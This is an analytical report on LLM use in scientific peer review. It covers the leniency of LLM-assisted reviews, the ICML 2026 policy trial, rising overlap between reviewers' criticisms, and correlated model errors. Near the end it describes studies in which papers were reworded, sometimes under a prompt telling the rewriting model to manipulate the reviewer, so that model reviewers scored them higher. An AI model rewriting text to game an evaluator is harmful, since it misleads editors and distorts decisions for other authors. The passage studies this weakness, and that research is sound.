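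Sharma and colleagues had GPT-4o review a sample of ICLR 2025 papers on its own. It gave almost every paper a 6 or a 7, and scored human-written papers 1.6 points higher than human reviewers did. The scores from reviewers who used LLMs were therefore much closer to those of unaided reviewers than to GPT-4o's. If one in seven of the reviewers who used LLMs had copied GPT-4o's score and the rest had scored as usual, their average would have risen by about the 0.24 points observed.

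The leniency may also be specific to the models of that period. A reviewer who relies on Claude Opus 5.5, which Guo found far harsher than Opus 4.6, could be harsher than an unaided colleague.

Scores in reviews flagged as LLM-assisted matched ICLR's final decision 73.8% of the time, compared with 77.7% for unflagged reviews. Sharma and colleagues take this as a sign that human reviews have more influence. The gap could equally result from the leniency of LLM-assisted reviews, because a reviewer who scores a weak paper generously will disagree with the decision however much weight the area chair gives the review.

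Area chairs' own use of LLMs was associated with more acceptances. Sharma and colleagues flagged 49% of the ICLR 2025 meta-reviews for LLM use. Across the 2024 and 2025 editions, papers with flagged meta-reviews had about 24% higher odds of acceptance than papers with unflagged meta-reviews and the same mean and spread of scores. The reported interval is too narrow for a sample of 19,000 papers, by a factor of at least five, but a corrected interval would probably still exclude zero.

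LLMs themselves don't seem to be more lenient than area chairs. When GPT-4o decided on 230 ICLR 2025 papers based on their reviews, it accepted 19.1%, while the area chairs had accepted 46.5%. Sharma and colleagues suggest that area chairs may use LLMs more readily for acceptances, where they mostly have to summarise praise, and write rejections themselves. If so, the decision would influence whether they use an LLM, rather than the LLM influencing the decision.

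### How reviewers rated originality

NeurIPS 2025 asked every reviewer to rate originality from 1 to 4, which measures their judgement of it more directly than counting sentences does. On human-written papers, LLM-assisted reviewers gave an average of 2.84 and other reviewers 2.78. When Sharma and colleagues compared reviews of the same paper, the gap was 0.10 points across 2,631 human-written papers. It was 0.16 points across 66 LLM-assisted papers, but the difference between these two gaps could easily be due to chance.

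A difference of a tenth of a point is small when individual ratings typically vary by about 0.6, but with this many papers it is unlikely to be due to chance. It would be expected if LLM-assisted reviewers more often missed earlier work that makes an idea less new. A simpler explanation is that they were more generous in general, since they also rated quality, clarity and significance about 0.07 points higher. Despite these higher ratings, their overall scores for human-written papers were within 0.01 points of other reviewers'.

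When GPT-4o reviewed NeurIPS 2025 papers on its own, it rated human-written papers higher than human reviewers did, most of all on originality (0.83 points higher, compared with 0.52 for quality and 0.27 for clarity). Reviewers who had LLM help evidently did not simply adopt such ratings.

These ratings have two limits as evidence of what reviewers pay attention to. NeurIPS had accepted 95% of the papers in the data, so most of the papers that reviewers found unoriginal are missing, and at ICLR the leniency was concentrated on weak papers. The form also requires every reviewer to enter a number, so a 3 can come from someone who spent an hour comparing the paper with earlier work or from someone who never considered its originality.

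### The trial at ICML 2026

Observational studies can't separate the effect of an LLM from the habits of the people who choose to use one. To address this, Kim and colleagues ran a randomised trial of ICML's two policies. The conservative policy banned LLMs, while the permissive policy allowed them for reading and polishing but not for judging the paper.

The trial had two randomisations, both of which respected people's stated preferences. First, the organisers took the 16,877 papers whose authors had agreed to either policy and switched a random tenth (1,686) to the conservative one. The other 15,191 stayed permissive. Second, they took reviewers who were willing to work under either policy and whose assigned papers all allowed the permissive one, and randomly assigned 1,008 to the conservative policy and 912 to the permissive one. Because 940 papers had at least one reviewer from each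 group, Kim and colleagues could compare the two groups within the same paper.

Switching a paper's policy changed who could review it as well as the rule they worked under. A conservative paper could have only conservative-policy reviewers, some of whom had asked for the ban, while a permissive paper could also have reviewers who had asked to use LLMs. The first randomisation therefore measures the effect of a paper's policy, including its effect on who reviews the paper. The second changes only the rule that a given reviewer works under.

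| Outcome | Papers switched to conservative | Papers left permissive | Same paper: permissive minus conservative reviewers (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 27.0% | 26.5% | no comparison possible |
| Score (1 to 6) | 3.31 | 3.32 | 0.002 (−0.067 to 0.071) |
| Confidence (1 to 5) | 3.57 | 3.55 | 0.004 (−0.064 to 0.072) |
| Length in characters | 3,383 | 3,633 | 199 (44 to 354) |
| Area chair's quality rating, standardised | −0.05 | 0.03 | −0.007 (−0.112 to 0.097) |

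The policy had no detectable effect on decisions or scores, and almost none on confidence. Reviews were longer under the permissive policy, by about 7% (roughly 40 words) in the comparison between papers and 5.5% in the comparison within papers.

Area chairs rated each review from 0 to 6, and Kim and colleagues rescaled the ratings to adjust for how strict or generous each area chair was. Reviews of permissive papers were rated 0.08 higher on a scale from −2.5 to 2.5. Length seems to account for part of this difference. An extra 1,000 characters was associated with a rating 0.20 higher, and adjusting for length halved the difference to 0.04. Kim and colleagues point to an experiment at NeurIPS 2022 in which evaluators gave higher ratings to reviews that the experimenters had padded without adding useful information. Area chairs may likewise have mistaken length for quality.

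The opposite effect is also possible, because ICML told area chairs to give the lowest rating to any review that appeared to be fully LLM-generated. Obvious LLM text would therefore lower a review's rating regardless of the review's content.

The comparison within papers found no difference in quality ratings, but only 560 papers had ratings from both groups. The comparison's interval includes 0.08, so the two results are compatible. It is also possible that the reviewers who asked for the permissive policy simply write reviews that get higher ratings.

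Kim and colleagues do not report which aspects the reviewers discussed, so the lack of an effect on scores does not rule out a shift in attention. They also do not report the form's originality ratings by policy. Those ratings and a count of the aspects discussed in the 940 pairs would be a better test for such a shift than anything published so far, because the reviewers filled in the same form for the same papers in the same weeks.

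### From the policy to the use of LLMs

A trial of a policy measures the effect of telling reviewers which rule applies, whether or not they obey it. Conference organisers choosing between rules need to know this effect, since they can't control how well reviewers comply. It differs from the effect of using an LLM, because some reviewers used one despite the ban and others had permission but did not. The policy cannot have changed either group's scores by changing their LLM use.

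Dividing the effect of the assignment by the change in LLM use estimates the effect on reviewers who changed their use because of the rule. If permission leads one reviewer in ten to start using an LLM and the average score rises by 0.01, those reviewers must have raised their scores by 0.1 on average. The estimate depends heavily on how one measures use. In Kim and colleagues' data, the two randomised groups differed by 12.8 percentage points in the share of reviews that Pangram classed as human-written, while survey respondents under the two policies differed by 69 percentage points in reported use.

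| Measure of use | Change in use | Calculation | Interval for the effect of use on the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 12.8 points | −0.067/0.128 to 0.071/0.128 | −0.52 to 0.55 |
| Self-reports | 69 points | −0.067/0.69 to 0.071/0.69 | −0.10 to 0.10 |

On a scale from 1 to 6, the first interval is consistent with LLM use raising or lowering a reviewer's score by as much as half a point. The second would mean that any effect is small.

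The calculation assumes that the policy affects scores only by changing LLM use. That would be false if, for example, the ban made reviewers more careful in general. It also assumes that the ban led no one to use an LLM, and that LLM use is a single activity that a reviewer either does or doesn't do. The last assumption is the least realistic, since polishing a paragraph and asking for a paper's main idea are unlikely to have the same effect.

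Both measures of the change are also uncertain. Pangram doesn't detect LLM help with reading, so its estimate of 12.8 points may be too low. That estimate also comes from a sample of 500 reviews per group, so the true change in Pangram's figure could be between about 7 and 19 points. If the change were 7 points, the interval would widen to roughly one point either way.

The survey respondents were not the randomised group. Many had chosen their policy, and reviewers who broke the rules were missing from the survey or had reason to hide their LLM use. The real change was therefore probably smaller than 69 points and between the values in the two rows of the table.

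The observational estimates would fit inside most of that range. Converted from ICLR's ten-point scale to ICML's six-point scale, the leniency that Russo Latona and colleagues found is about 0.08 points, and the leniency that Sharma and colleagues found is about 0.14. Only the self-reports would make the trial precise enough to exclude 0.14, and even they would not exclude 0.08. The comparison between papers gives a narrower interval than the Pangram one in the table, from about −0.1 to 0.2, but it mixes the effect of LLMs with the effect of having different reviewers.

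The trial is harder to reconcile with the claim about acceptance. Pangram classed 58.8% of reviews of the switched papers as human-written, against 37.0% for permissive papers. With just under four reviews each, permissive papers had on average about 0.8 more reviews with signs of LLM text. If each such review raised the chance of acceptance by 3.1 percentage points, as at ICLR 2024, ICML's acceptance rate should have been about 2.6 points higher for permissive papers. It was 0.5 points lower, with a 95% interval from 2.7 lower to 1.7 higher. The estimated gap in LLM text comes from a few hundred reviews, and the true gap could be half as large, which would make the two results compatible. Reviewers in 2026 also had different models, so the ICLR effect may have been real in 2023 and faded since.

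## Do the reviewers of one paper now raise the same points?

Journals and conferences ask several people to review a paper partly so that each will find problems the others miss. If two reviewers take their criticisms from the same language model, the area chair learns little more from two reports than from one. Before ChatGPT, two ICLR reviews of the same paper had an average of about 0.5 problems in common. That average has since more than doubled, and most of the increase came in one year.

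### Counting shared problems

Gusev measures repetition by critique overlap, which is the number of problems that two reviews share divided by the number in the shorter list. If *A* and *B* are the sets of problems in the two reviews, then

*o*(*A*, *B*) = |*A* ∩ *B*| / min(|*A*|, |*B*|)

Suppose one reviewer of the imaginary flood-forecasting paper lists 6 problems, another lists 8, and one problem is on both lists. The overlap is the number of shared problems divided by the length of the shorter list, which is 1/6, or 17%. If all 6 problems on the shorter list were also on the longer one, the overlap would be 100%, even though the longer list has two more problems. Gusev averages the overlap over all pairs of reviews of a paper, and then over papers.

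The OpenAI model GPT-6 Luna counted the problems in two passes. In the first, it read one review at a time and listed each problem that the authors could resolve with one fix, along with a quotation from the review. In the second, it saw only the lists for one paper and grouped the entries that the same fix would resolve. "No comparison with the water agencies' forecasts" and "Why are the agencies' forecasts not among the baselines?" would count as one problem, but complaints about two missing baselines would count as two.

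In the first pass, Luna's quotations matched 96.7% of the 1,930 criticisms that people had already separated in the *Nature*-family reviews from Kim, Yoon and colleagues. The second pass has no human check, because no public dataset marks which criticisms in different reviews are the same. Gusev instead compared Luna's matches with the majority vote of three other models. The majority confirmed 84% of Luna's matches, and Luna found 78% of the matches that the majority accepted. When each of the four models did the whole job on a test sample, average overlap ranged from 11% to 15%, so the level depends on the model. But with all four, overlap rose by at least seven percentage points between ICLR 2026 and ICLR 2027.

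### A jump between two editions

| ICLR edition | Critique overlap | Problems per review | Problems shared by two reviews | New problems in a third review | Different problems in three reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 10.0% | 7.57 | 0.49 | 6.68 | 21.32 |
| 2023 | 10.8% | 7.06 | 0.49 | 6.17 | 19.79 |
| 2024 | 8.9% | 6.87 | 0.42 | 6.11 | 19.44 |
| 2025 | 9.1% | 7.20 | 0.45 | 6.38 | 20.34 |
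| 2026 | 12.0% | 7.20 | 0.61 | 6.12 | 19.92 |
| 2027 | 21.3% | 7.31 | 1.10 | 5.46 | 18.98 |

The novelty box on the 2023 form explains that year's small peak in overlap. Overlap fell by 1.1 points when Gusev deleted the box from the 2023 reviews, but by only 0.2 points when he deleted the questions box from the 2024 reviews.

The 2026 and 2027 figures are comparable because both come from reviews collected during the discussion with authors. For earlier editions, Gusev had only the final reviews, which reviewers may have revised, so the smaller change from 2025 to 2026 is less certain.

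Three reviews together raised 19.0 different problems per paper in 2027, down from 19.9 the year before, so authors lost about one in twenty even though overlap between reviews nearly doubled. A third review raised 7.31 problems on average and shared 1.10 with each of the other two. About 0.35 of a problem was on all three lists, and subtracting both overlaps removes it twice, so we add it back once. The third review therefore added 7.31 − 1.10 − 1.10 + 0.35 = 5.46 new problems, compared with 6.12 the year before. Repetition changed more, since the number of problems that all three reviewers raised more than doubled, from about 0.15 per paper to about 0.35.

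ICLR's new request for "critical" weaknesses may have contributed here too, though Gusev did not test its effect on overlap. Reviewers probably agree more about a paper's critical faults than about everything they could mention. The content of their lists changed under the new form, though the lists did not get shorter. Between the 2020–2022 editions and 2027, complaints about clarity fell from 24% to 10% of criticisms, and complaints about typos fell from 6% to 1%. Requests about the scope of the experiments rose from 13% to 18%, and requests about statistical rigour rose from 2% to 7%.

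The growing agreement isn't mainly about novelty either. In 2022, 42% of the problems reviewers shared involved clarity, novelty or reproducibility. That share had already fallen to 28% by 2026, before the new form, and was 22% in 2027. When Gusev removed all criticisms in these three categories, overlap still rose from 11.9% to 21.9% between the last two editions.

Overlap rose less at other venues. It went from 8.0% to 9.1% at NeurIPS between 2024 and 2025, and from 8.4% to 11.6% at ICML between 2025 and 2026, when ICML also changed its form. Among the journals, it rose most at F1000 and its sister platforms, where the 2026 figure was 5.8 points above the average for 2019 to 2023, and at PLOS, where it was 2.5 points above. It did not rise at *BMC Medicine*, although those data end in 2025.

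### Two flagged reviews of the same paper

Some papers have a flaw that every reviewer sees, so Gusev compared pairs of reviews within a paper. For each paper with at least two reviews that the detector MELD flagged and two that it did not, he subtracted the overlap between unflagged reviews from the overlap between flagged ones. He repeated the comparison with a second detector, GigaCheck.

| Reviews | Extra overlap between flagged reviews, MELD (95% interval) | The same, GigaCheck |
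|---|---|---|
| ICLR 2024 and 2025 | 3.0 points (1.7 to 4.4) | 2.2 (0.9 to 3.6) |
| ICLR 2026 and 2027 | 4.5 (3.9 to 5.1) | 5.4 (4.4 to 6.5) |
| NeurIPS 2024 and 2025 | 4.7 (3.3 to 6.1) | 5.1 (2.7 to 7.5) |
| ICML 2025 and 2026 | 4.0 (3.1 to 5.0) | 5.5 (4.4 to 6.7) |
| Five journal sources, 2024 to 2026 | 5.0 (1.6 to 8.5) | 3.7 (−0.5 to 7.9) |

Only 230 journal papers had enough reviews for this comparison. Gusev's main journal estimate, 5.4 points, comes from a regression that gives each paper its own baseline. This allows it to include papers with three reviews, for a total of 2,228 papers. The difference is clear at F1000, PLOS and Copernicus, but could be due to chance at *BMC Medicine* and SciPost.

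The same regression gives 7.7 points for ICLR 2026 and 2027, well above the 4.5 in the table. This is probably because the simpler method behind the table's figure needs four reviews of a paper, and at most about a tenth of the 2027 papers had that many. The 4.5 points therefore mostly describe the 2026 edition, from before the jump.

Similar wording could make Luna more likely to match two criticisms even if the reviewers meant different things. To test this, Gusev had Luna rework two human reviews of each of 600 ICLR papers from before ChatGPT while keeping their points. Polishing the language raised the overlap by 0.5 points, and rewriting each review from an outline raised it by 0.9. The 0.9 figure has a margin of error of about 1.6 points, so style could account for much of the 3.0-point difference in the earlier ICLR editions, but probably not all of the 4.5-point difference in the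 later ones.

MELD might also give high scores to people who write conventionally and make conventional criticisms, with or without an LLM. If so, the difference should also appear in old reviews. Gusev took the ICLR reviews for 2020 to 2023 and treated the 45% with the highest MELD scores as flagged. These reviews overlapped less than the others, by 3.3 points in 2020 and by 1.2 points in 2021 and 2022. In 2023 the two groups had almost equal overlap.

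Reviewers who are short of time may both use LLMs and stick to the obvious criticisms. Neither check rules this out, and Gusev does not claim that LLM use has a causal effect.

Overlap also rose between unflagged reviews, from 9.0% in 2025 to 10.8% in 2026 and 14.5% in 2027. If overlap between all pairs had risen as much as it did between unflagged reviews from 2026 to 2027, ICLR's overall overlap would have risen by 3.7 points instead of 9.3. Gusev attributes the other 5.6 points arithmetically, not causally, to pairs with flagged reviews. Overlap between unflagged reviews may have risen because some reviewers put an LLM's points in their own words. The new form could also have raised it without any LLM.

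The number of flagged reviews matters less than one would expect. MELD flagged both reviews in 21% of pairs in 2026 and 40% in 2027. Had each kind of pair kept its 2026 overlap, this shift would have raised the average only from 12.0% to 12.6%. Nearly all of the jump came from higher overlap within each kind of pair:

| Reviews flagged in the pair | Overlap, ICLR 2026 | Overlap, ICLR 2027 |
|---|---|---|
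| Neither | 10.8% | 14.5% |
| One | 11.9% | 17.9% |
| Both | 14.1% | 27.5% |

The rows cover different papers as well as different reviews, so they overstate the difference a flag makes. But the content of flagged reviews evidently changed a lot between the two editions. Reviewers may have switched from asking LLMs to polish their prose to asking them for a paper's weaknesses, or the newer models may give different people more similar lists of weaknesses. Either explanation would fit the jump in criticism of appendices in the later edition.

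### When models do all the reviewing

LLMs given the same paper tend to produce the same criticisms. Gusev, Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do AI Reviewers Converge?*, found that LLM-generated reviews resemble each other more than human reviews do. Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, reached the same result with 60 papers from ICLR 2026. They turned each review into a vector and measured how closely the vectors for each paper aligned, with 1 meaning that they point in the same direction. The average was 0.88 for LLM-generated reviews and 0.81 for the conference's own reviews.

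This kind of similarity reflects both wording and content, and can miss a change in the criticisms. Gusev found that it had been rising at ICLR since 2020 but barely changed between 2026 and 2027, when critique overlap jumped.

The evidence from Kim, Yoon and colleagues is more direct, because they compared individual criticisms. They paired every criticism in one review with every criticism in another review of the same paper, and counted a pair as similar if both made the same complaint about the same part of the paper. About 21% of the pairs from two models were similar, compared with 3% of the pairs from two people. (This 21% isn't comparable with ICLR's 21.3%, which is a share of a list.)

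List length explains part of the sevenfold difference. The models wrote about four criticisms each, so two lists that match one for one have 4 similar pairs out of 16, or 25%. The human reviewers wrote about nine each, so two matching lists would have 9 out of 81, or 11%. Even so, the models came much closer to these maximums than the human reviewers did.

A single model among human reviewers did not cause this repetition. A model's review covered 27.1% of a human reviewer's criticisms, compared with 25.8% for another person's review. A panel's independence is therefore at risk mainly when several of its reviewers rely on LLMs, which is now common at ICLR.

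*Homogenization or Epistemic Pluralism*, a 2026 sociology study, simulates review at a large computer science conference with different mixtures of human and LLM reviewers. The LLM reviews were more favourable and more alike. As their share grew, decisions became more positive and shifted towards application-focused papers, away from foundational and critical work. The shift in topics matters more than the shift towards acceptance, because a conference can correct for general leniency by raising its threshold but would still select different papers. It is doubtful how far either result applies to newer models, given how much harsher Claude became between two versions. The simulated reviewers also had no human to overrule them.

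How similar LLM reviews are depends partly on the system's design. *ScholarPeer* (2026) describes a reviewing tool made of several cooperating LLM agents and scores the diversity of its reviews at 0.31, compared with 0.43 for human committees and 0.01 to 0.02 for models fine-tuned to write reviews. In *When AI Reviews Train AI Reviewers* (2026), models trained on LLM-generated reviews gave a narrower range of ratings and wrote more similar reviews of the same paper. Conferences that publish their reviews also supply training data, so this could become a practical problem as the share of reviews flagged as LLM-generated grows.

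### How many reviewers does a panel really have?

Averaging several scores helps because one reviewer's mistake tends to offset another's. Suppose each reviewer's score is the paper's true merit plus an error, all errors have variance σ², and any two have correlation ρ. The average of *n* scores then has an error variance of

σ²[1 + (*n* − 1)ρ] / *n*

With *m* fully independent reviewers it would be σ²/*m*. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of reviewers:

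*m* = *n* / [1 + (*n* − 1)ρ]

| Reviewers | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.2 | ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 2.1 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 4 | 2.5 | 1.6 |
| 8 | 8 | 3.3 | 1.8 |

If a single score is typically off by one point, the average of three scores is off by 0.58 when their errors are independent and by 0.82 when the errors have a correlation (ρ) of 0.5. In the correlated case, the second and third reviewers remove less than half as much error as they would if they were independent. Recruiting more reviewers doesn't solve this, because the effective number of independent reviewers can never exceed 1/ρ. At ρ = 0.5, even a hundred reviewers are equivalent to fewer than two independent ones.

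These correlations are illustrative, as nobody has measured ρ for human reviewers with LLM help. It would be wrong to put ICLR's 21.3% critique overlap into the formula, because overlap counts shared criticisms, which may be correct, while ρ describes shared errors in the scores. Two reviewers who both notice a real gap in a proof overlap without sharing an error. Reviewers who raise entirely different problems could still both score the paper too high because neither knew of the earlier work it repeats.

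These values are realistic for LLMs working without people. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models judge how pairs of sentences relate logically and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The average error correlation was 0.39, so by the formula the nine models counted as 2.2 independent models. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten models chose the better of two answers. They had a correlation of 0.21 and counted as 3.5 independent models.

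Using models from different companies doesn't remove the correlation. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested over 350 models and found that larger and more accurate ones had highly correlated errors, even when their designs and developers differed. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time.

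*Second Opinions or Echoes?* (Wei, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) found a similar result for paper reviews, using up to eight models to review 1,404 submissions to six machine-learning conferences. One model's scores agreed with human reviewers' scores about as well as another person's did, but the eight models' combined scores agreed only as well as those of 2.4 to 3.0 people. The models' errors were two to four times as correlated as those of human reviewers. An "error" here is a departure from recorded human judgements, so a model that was right when the reviewers were wrong would count as mistaken. None of six remedies, including more varied models and instructions that discouraged conformity, restored independence while improving the scores.

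Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #20* (2026) reports that discussion did not bring the models' ratings closer to the human ratings either, although the ratings moved closer together after the models read each other's reviews.

### Agreement about real flaws

Higher overlap could also mean that reviewers have become better at finding weaknesses. In the 1998 experiment with eight planted weaknesses, reviewers found two on average. If all eight were equally easy to find and the reviewers worked independently, two reviewers would share half a weakness on average, and three would find 4.6 between them. If LLM help doubled each reviewer's count to four, two reviewers would share two weaknesses, half of each list, and three would find seven of the eight.

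LLMs may well be good enough for this. King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, compared LLM-generated reviews with reviews by well-paid experts, which editors and authors had judged unusually good. They found the LLM reviews better on every measure they tried. Shared points also seem to be somewhat more important on average. Among the models' correct criticisms in the *Nature*-family study, 64% of those a human reviewer had also raised were highly significant, compared with 58% of the rest.

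If the simple version of this explanation were right, three reviewers would find more problems between them, but the ICLR counts show that they found slightly fewer in 2027. However, Gusev counted a typo the same as a fatal error and did not assess whether any criticism was correct. If three reviewers each left out a remark about a typo and all noticed the same flaw in the experiment, their combined list would be shorter and more useful. This is plausible because complaints about typos and clarity fell. *When AI Reviews Train AI Reviewers* also cautions that greater diversity does not necessarily mean better reviews.

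Reviewers can detect more problems and still become less independent of each other, and evidence from the panels of LLMs suggests that both happen. The eight models in the study by Wei, Mueller and colleagues missed between 33% and 47% of the weaknesses that human reviewers had raised, even with all their reviews combined. Reviewers who rely on different models from this group are likely to overlook many of the same problems. Critique overlap cannot measure these shared omissions because it compares only the problems that reviewers raise.

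Agreement is also weaker evidence when its sources are not independent. When all nine of Kohli's models gave the same answer, they were wrong 9% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never have agreed on a wrong answer. If two reviewers copy the same incorrect criticism from a model, they appear to have found the same fault separately, so the area chair has less reason to check it.

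## What could these changes cost journals and conferences?

An editor who sees the same criticism in two reports now has to work out whether both reviewers found it themselves or one model generated it. Critics of LLM-assisted review predict several problems like this. Researchers have observed some of them in real reviewing or in tests of models. Others are inferred from those observations, and some are conjecture.

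| Possible cost | Status | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| A good summary no longer shows that the reviewer read the paper | Inferred | Reviewers can get a summary from a model, but it is unclear how many now skip the reading |
| Unusual work fares worse | Conjecture | One editor's account and an argument about shared tastes |
| A venue's standard moves when a company updates its model | Observed in models, inferred for venues | Different models and versions rate the same papers very differently |
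| Authors write to please models | Observed in models, conjecture about authors | Rewording a paper raises the scores that models give it |
| Reviewers take less responsibility, manuscripts leak, authors lose trust | Mostly conjecture | Individual cases and opinion surveys |
| Junior researchers lose practice in judging papers | Conjecture | Arguments about how people learn |

### What a summary used to prove

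Review forms include a summary partly so that the editor can tell at a glance whether the reviewer read the paper. Now that a model can write the summary, the editor needs another way to check.

A hypothetical example shows how much less an editor could learn from a poor summary. Suppose that 10% of reviewers don't read the paper properly, and that 90% of careful readers but only 20% of the others write a good summary. A poor summary then comes from a non-reader 0.08/(0.08 + 0.09) = 47% of the time, far above the 10% base rate. If a model lets 95% of the non-readers submit a good summary, the figure drops to 0.005/(0.005 + 0.09) = 5%. That is below the base rate, so a poor summary becomes weak evidence that the reviewer did read the paper.

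Detailed criticism may not show editors that a reviewer has read the paper, because current models supply detail most readily, including by pointing out mismatches between appendices. Reviews were arguably never a strong check on this, since a reviewer could always paraphrase the abstract.

At *Organization Science*, editors may already be doing extra work because of AI-written reviews. Gartenberg and colleagues found these reviews much harder to read, by 2.4 standard deviations on a formula based on the length of words and sentences. They infer that editors need more time to understand them, but did not measure that time. They also found little sign that the reviews changed decisions. Editors rejected manuscripts with wholly AI-written reviews about 3 percentage points more often than manuscripts with none, but the 95% interval runs from 9 points less often to 15 points more. Gartenberg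 and colleagues think it very likely that editors ignored these reviews and relied on their own judgement or on the human reviewers. If so, the reviews added to editors' work without making decisions worse, although the interval is too wide to rule out worse decisions.

### Unusual work and fixable detail

In *AI-assisted reviews will result in ordinary, uncontroversial research*, Nesseler (2026) argues that research will become uniform if reviewers' reports always contain the same demands about structure and methods. As guest editor, Nesseler handled a paper whose theory looked less solid than its empirical part, and so chose two reviewers with a background in theory. Both recommended rejection, but they wrote mostly about method. One criticised the power analysis (the calculation of how large a sample the study needs), proposed a different econometric model and suggested having an LLM recategorise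 the data. Both reports ended with ethics, which the paper already covered in a paragraph. Nesseler suspected that an LLM had written large parts of both reports.

For that to follow, LLM help must push reports towards method, editors must accept that emphasis, and unusual papers must depend more than others on a reviewer who defends the idea. The evidence on the first premise is mixed. The growth of appendix criticism at ICLR fits Nesseler's account, but at *Organization Science* AI-written reviews discussed theory more and data less. The evidence on the second is a single case, in which Nesseler refused to reject the paper and stood down, but expected the next editor to use the reviews and reject it. Neither reviewer had declared any use of AI. The third premise is plausible, because a conventional paper can be revised to satisfy a list of requests for further checks, while a paper that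 asks a new kind of question may have no standard checks to run.

Human reviewers don't reliably favour unusual work either. Evaluators in Boudreau and colleagues' grant experiment marked down the most novel proposals, and at the journals that Teplitskiy and colleagues studied, the preference for novelty came mostly from editors. LLM-assisted reports would therefore do the most damage where editors can't use them to tell which papers are novel.

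Wilder, in *Equilibrium effects of LLM reviewing*, gives a better reason for concern. Unusual papers now get in partly by luck, when they reach sympathetic reviewers, and unlucky authors can try elsewhere. Suppose one reviewer in three likes such a paper, and a conference accepts it if at least two of its three reviewers like it. If reviewers judge independently, the paper has a 7/27 (26%) chance at each conference, and a 59% chance that at least one of three conferences would accept it. Now suppose every reviewer at every conference follows the same model, which has a one-in-three chance of favouring the paper. The chance of acceptance at the first conference rises to 33%, but resubmitting never helps. Real reviewers are far from this extreme and use many different models, but the example shows that the harm from shared taste may not appear in any one conference's acceptance rate.

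### A standard that moves with the model

If reviewers adopt a model's assessment of how serious a paper's faults are, the company that updates the model also changes the venue's standard, without any decision by the editors. Guo found that a newer version of Claude rated the same submissions far more harshly, which shows that a model's standard can change a lot within months.

OpenAI's models have also differed in how many papers they accept. *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?* (Verma, 2026) reports a study in which six of them reviewed 137 manuscripts from the 2017 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o1 and o3-mini accepted nearly all the papers, while o3 and GPT-5 accepted about two thirds. The conference had accepted less than a quarter. Verma concludes that the models are not trustworthy reviewers. But the study gave them no target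 acceptance rate, and a conference with a fixed number of places could correct for uniform leniency by raising its threshold.

A conference can't easily correct its scores when some reviewers of the same batch use a lenient version of an LLM and others use a harsh one, because each paper's score then depends partly on which version its reviewers use. If a journal has no acceptance quota and all its reviewers switch to the harsher version at once, it may reject papers it would have published before the switch.

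Human standards vary as well. Baumann and colleagues cite an experiment at NeurIPS 2021 suggesting that about half the accepted papers would have received a different decision from other reviewers. That variation is larger than anything researchers have traced to a model update in real reviewing, and the ICML 2026 trial found no difference in scores between its two LLM policies. Most reviewers evidently don't copy a model's rating. But averaging several reviews partly cancels out differences between people, and it can't cancel out the effect of a change in a model that all the reviewers use.

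The danger is greatest where models are formally part of the decision. *The Challenges of Scientific Publishing*, an editor-in-chief's perspective, describes a plan at the journal *NEJM AI* to reach decisions within seven days using the opinions of an associate editor, ChatGPT-5 and Gemini 2.5. A human expert was still comparing their own opinion with the models'. Because two of the three opinions come from models, an update to either model could change the balance of opinions, unless the journal kept using the old version.

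### Papers written for the model

Wilder uses a simple example to show why authors might adapt to model reviewers. A borderline paper needs two favourable reviews out of three, and each human reviewer has a 50% chance of favouring it, so its chance of acceptance is also 50%. If a model replaces one reviewer and the authors know its review will be favourable, they need only one of the two remaining reviewers, and the chance rises to 75%. If they know its review will be unfavourable, they need both, and the chance falls to 25%. Authors would then have good reason to choose questions and methods that the model rates highly.

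Changing a paper's prose alone can raise the score a model gives it. Baumann and colleagues gave GPT-5.1 or GPT-5.4 the source files of 60 ICLR 2026 papers, each with an AI-generated review, and asked for rewrites. They ran no new experiments, and each rewrite cost about $0.25. Across four prompts, two rewriting models and three reviewing models, the average score rose by 0.45 on a scale from 1 to 10. Only one of the prompts told the rewriting model to manipulate the reviewer, but the score rose in nearly every combination of prompt and models.

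Most of the changes were stylistic, though some rewrites also added interpretations that the experiments did not support. The rewritten papers were more alike, too. Average similarity between their abstracts and introductions rose from 0.497 to 0.529 on a scale where 1 means the same direction of meaning. (Baumann and colleagues report 6,903 pairs of papers, although 60 papers make only 1,770, so it is unclear exactly what they compared.)

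In *Style over Substance*, Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of wording more carefully. They had Claude Opus 5 rewrite each of 504 papers from ICLR 2026, half accepted and half rejected, in a more confident and a less confident style, with instructions to leave the claims, evidence and structure unchanged. Six other models then reviewed the versions one at a time. All six favoured the confident version, and the points they raised also differed between versions. In another test, wording typical of native or non-native English writers had a much smaller effect, which varied between models.

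The cautious versions differed from the originals more than the confident versions did. The originals contained 1.5 hedges (words such as "may" and "appears") per 1,000 words, the confident versions 0.8 and the cautious versions 13.6. The result may therefore show mainly that models give lower scores to heavily hedged writing, in which case an author who writes normally has little to gain from sounding bolder. Some of that reduction could be reasonable, since "may" weakens a claim. Changes other than added confidence can also raise a score, since the rewrites in Baumann and colleagues' experiment scored higher despite containing more hedging words as well as more emphatic ones.

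Human reviewers respond to style too, and LLMs may judge papers in less native-like English more fairly than people do. Porsdam Mann and colleagues cite a 2020 experiment in which readers rated the same scientific content lower when its English was less native-like.

Both of these rewriting studies used only models as reviewers. To illustrate the possible effect on LLM-assisted review, suppose that one of a paper's four reviewers copies a model's score and the rewording doesn't affect the other three. The paper's mean score rises by 0.45/4, or about 0.11. In Sharma and colleagues' model of ICLR decisions, where each point multiplies the odds of acceptance by 28, that would raise a 50% chance of acceptance to about 59%. This is a large gain for $0.25, but few reviewers seem to copy scores.

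At *Organization Science*, where human editors decide, relying heavily on AI for prose did not help authors. The editors invited revisions of 3.2% of submissions with AI scores above 70%, compared with 11.9% of those below 15%. When Gartenberg and colleagues compared submissions by the same author, the effect of AI writing was no longer significant, so the gap probably exists mainly because authors who write weaker papers use more AI.

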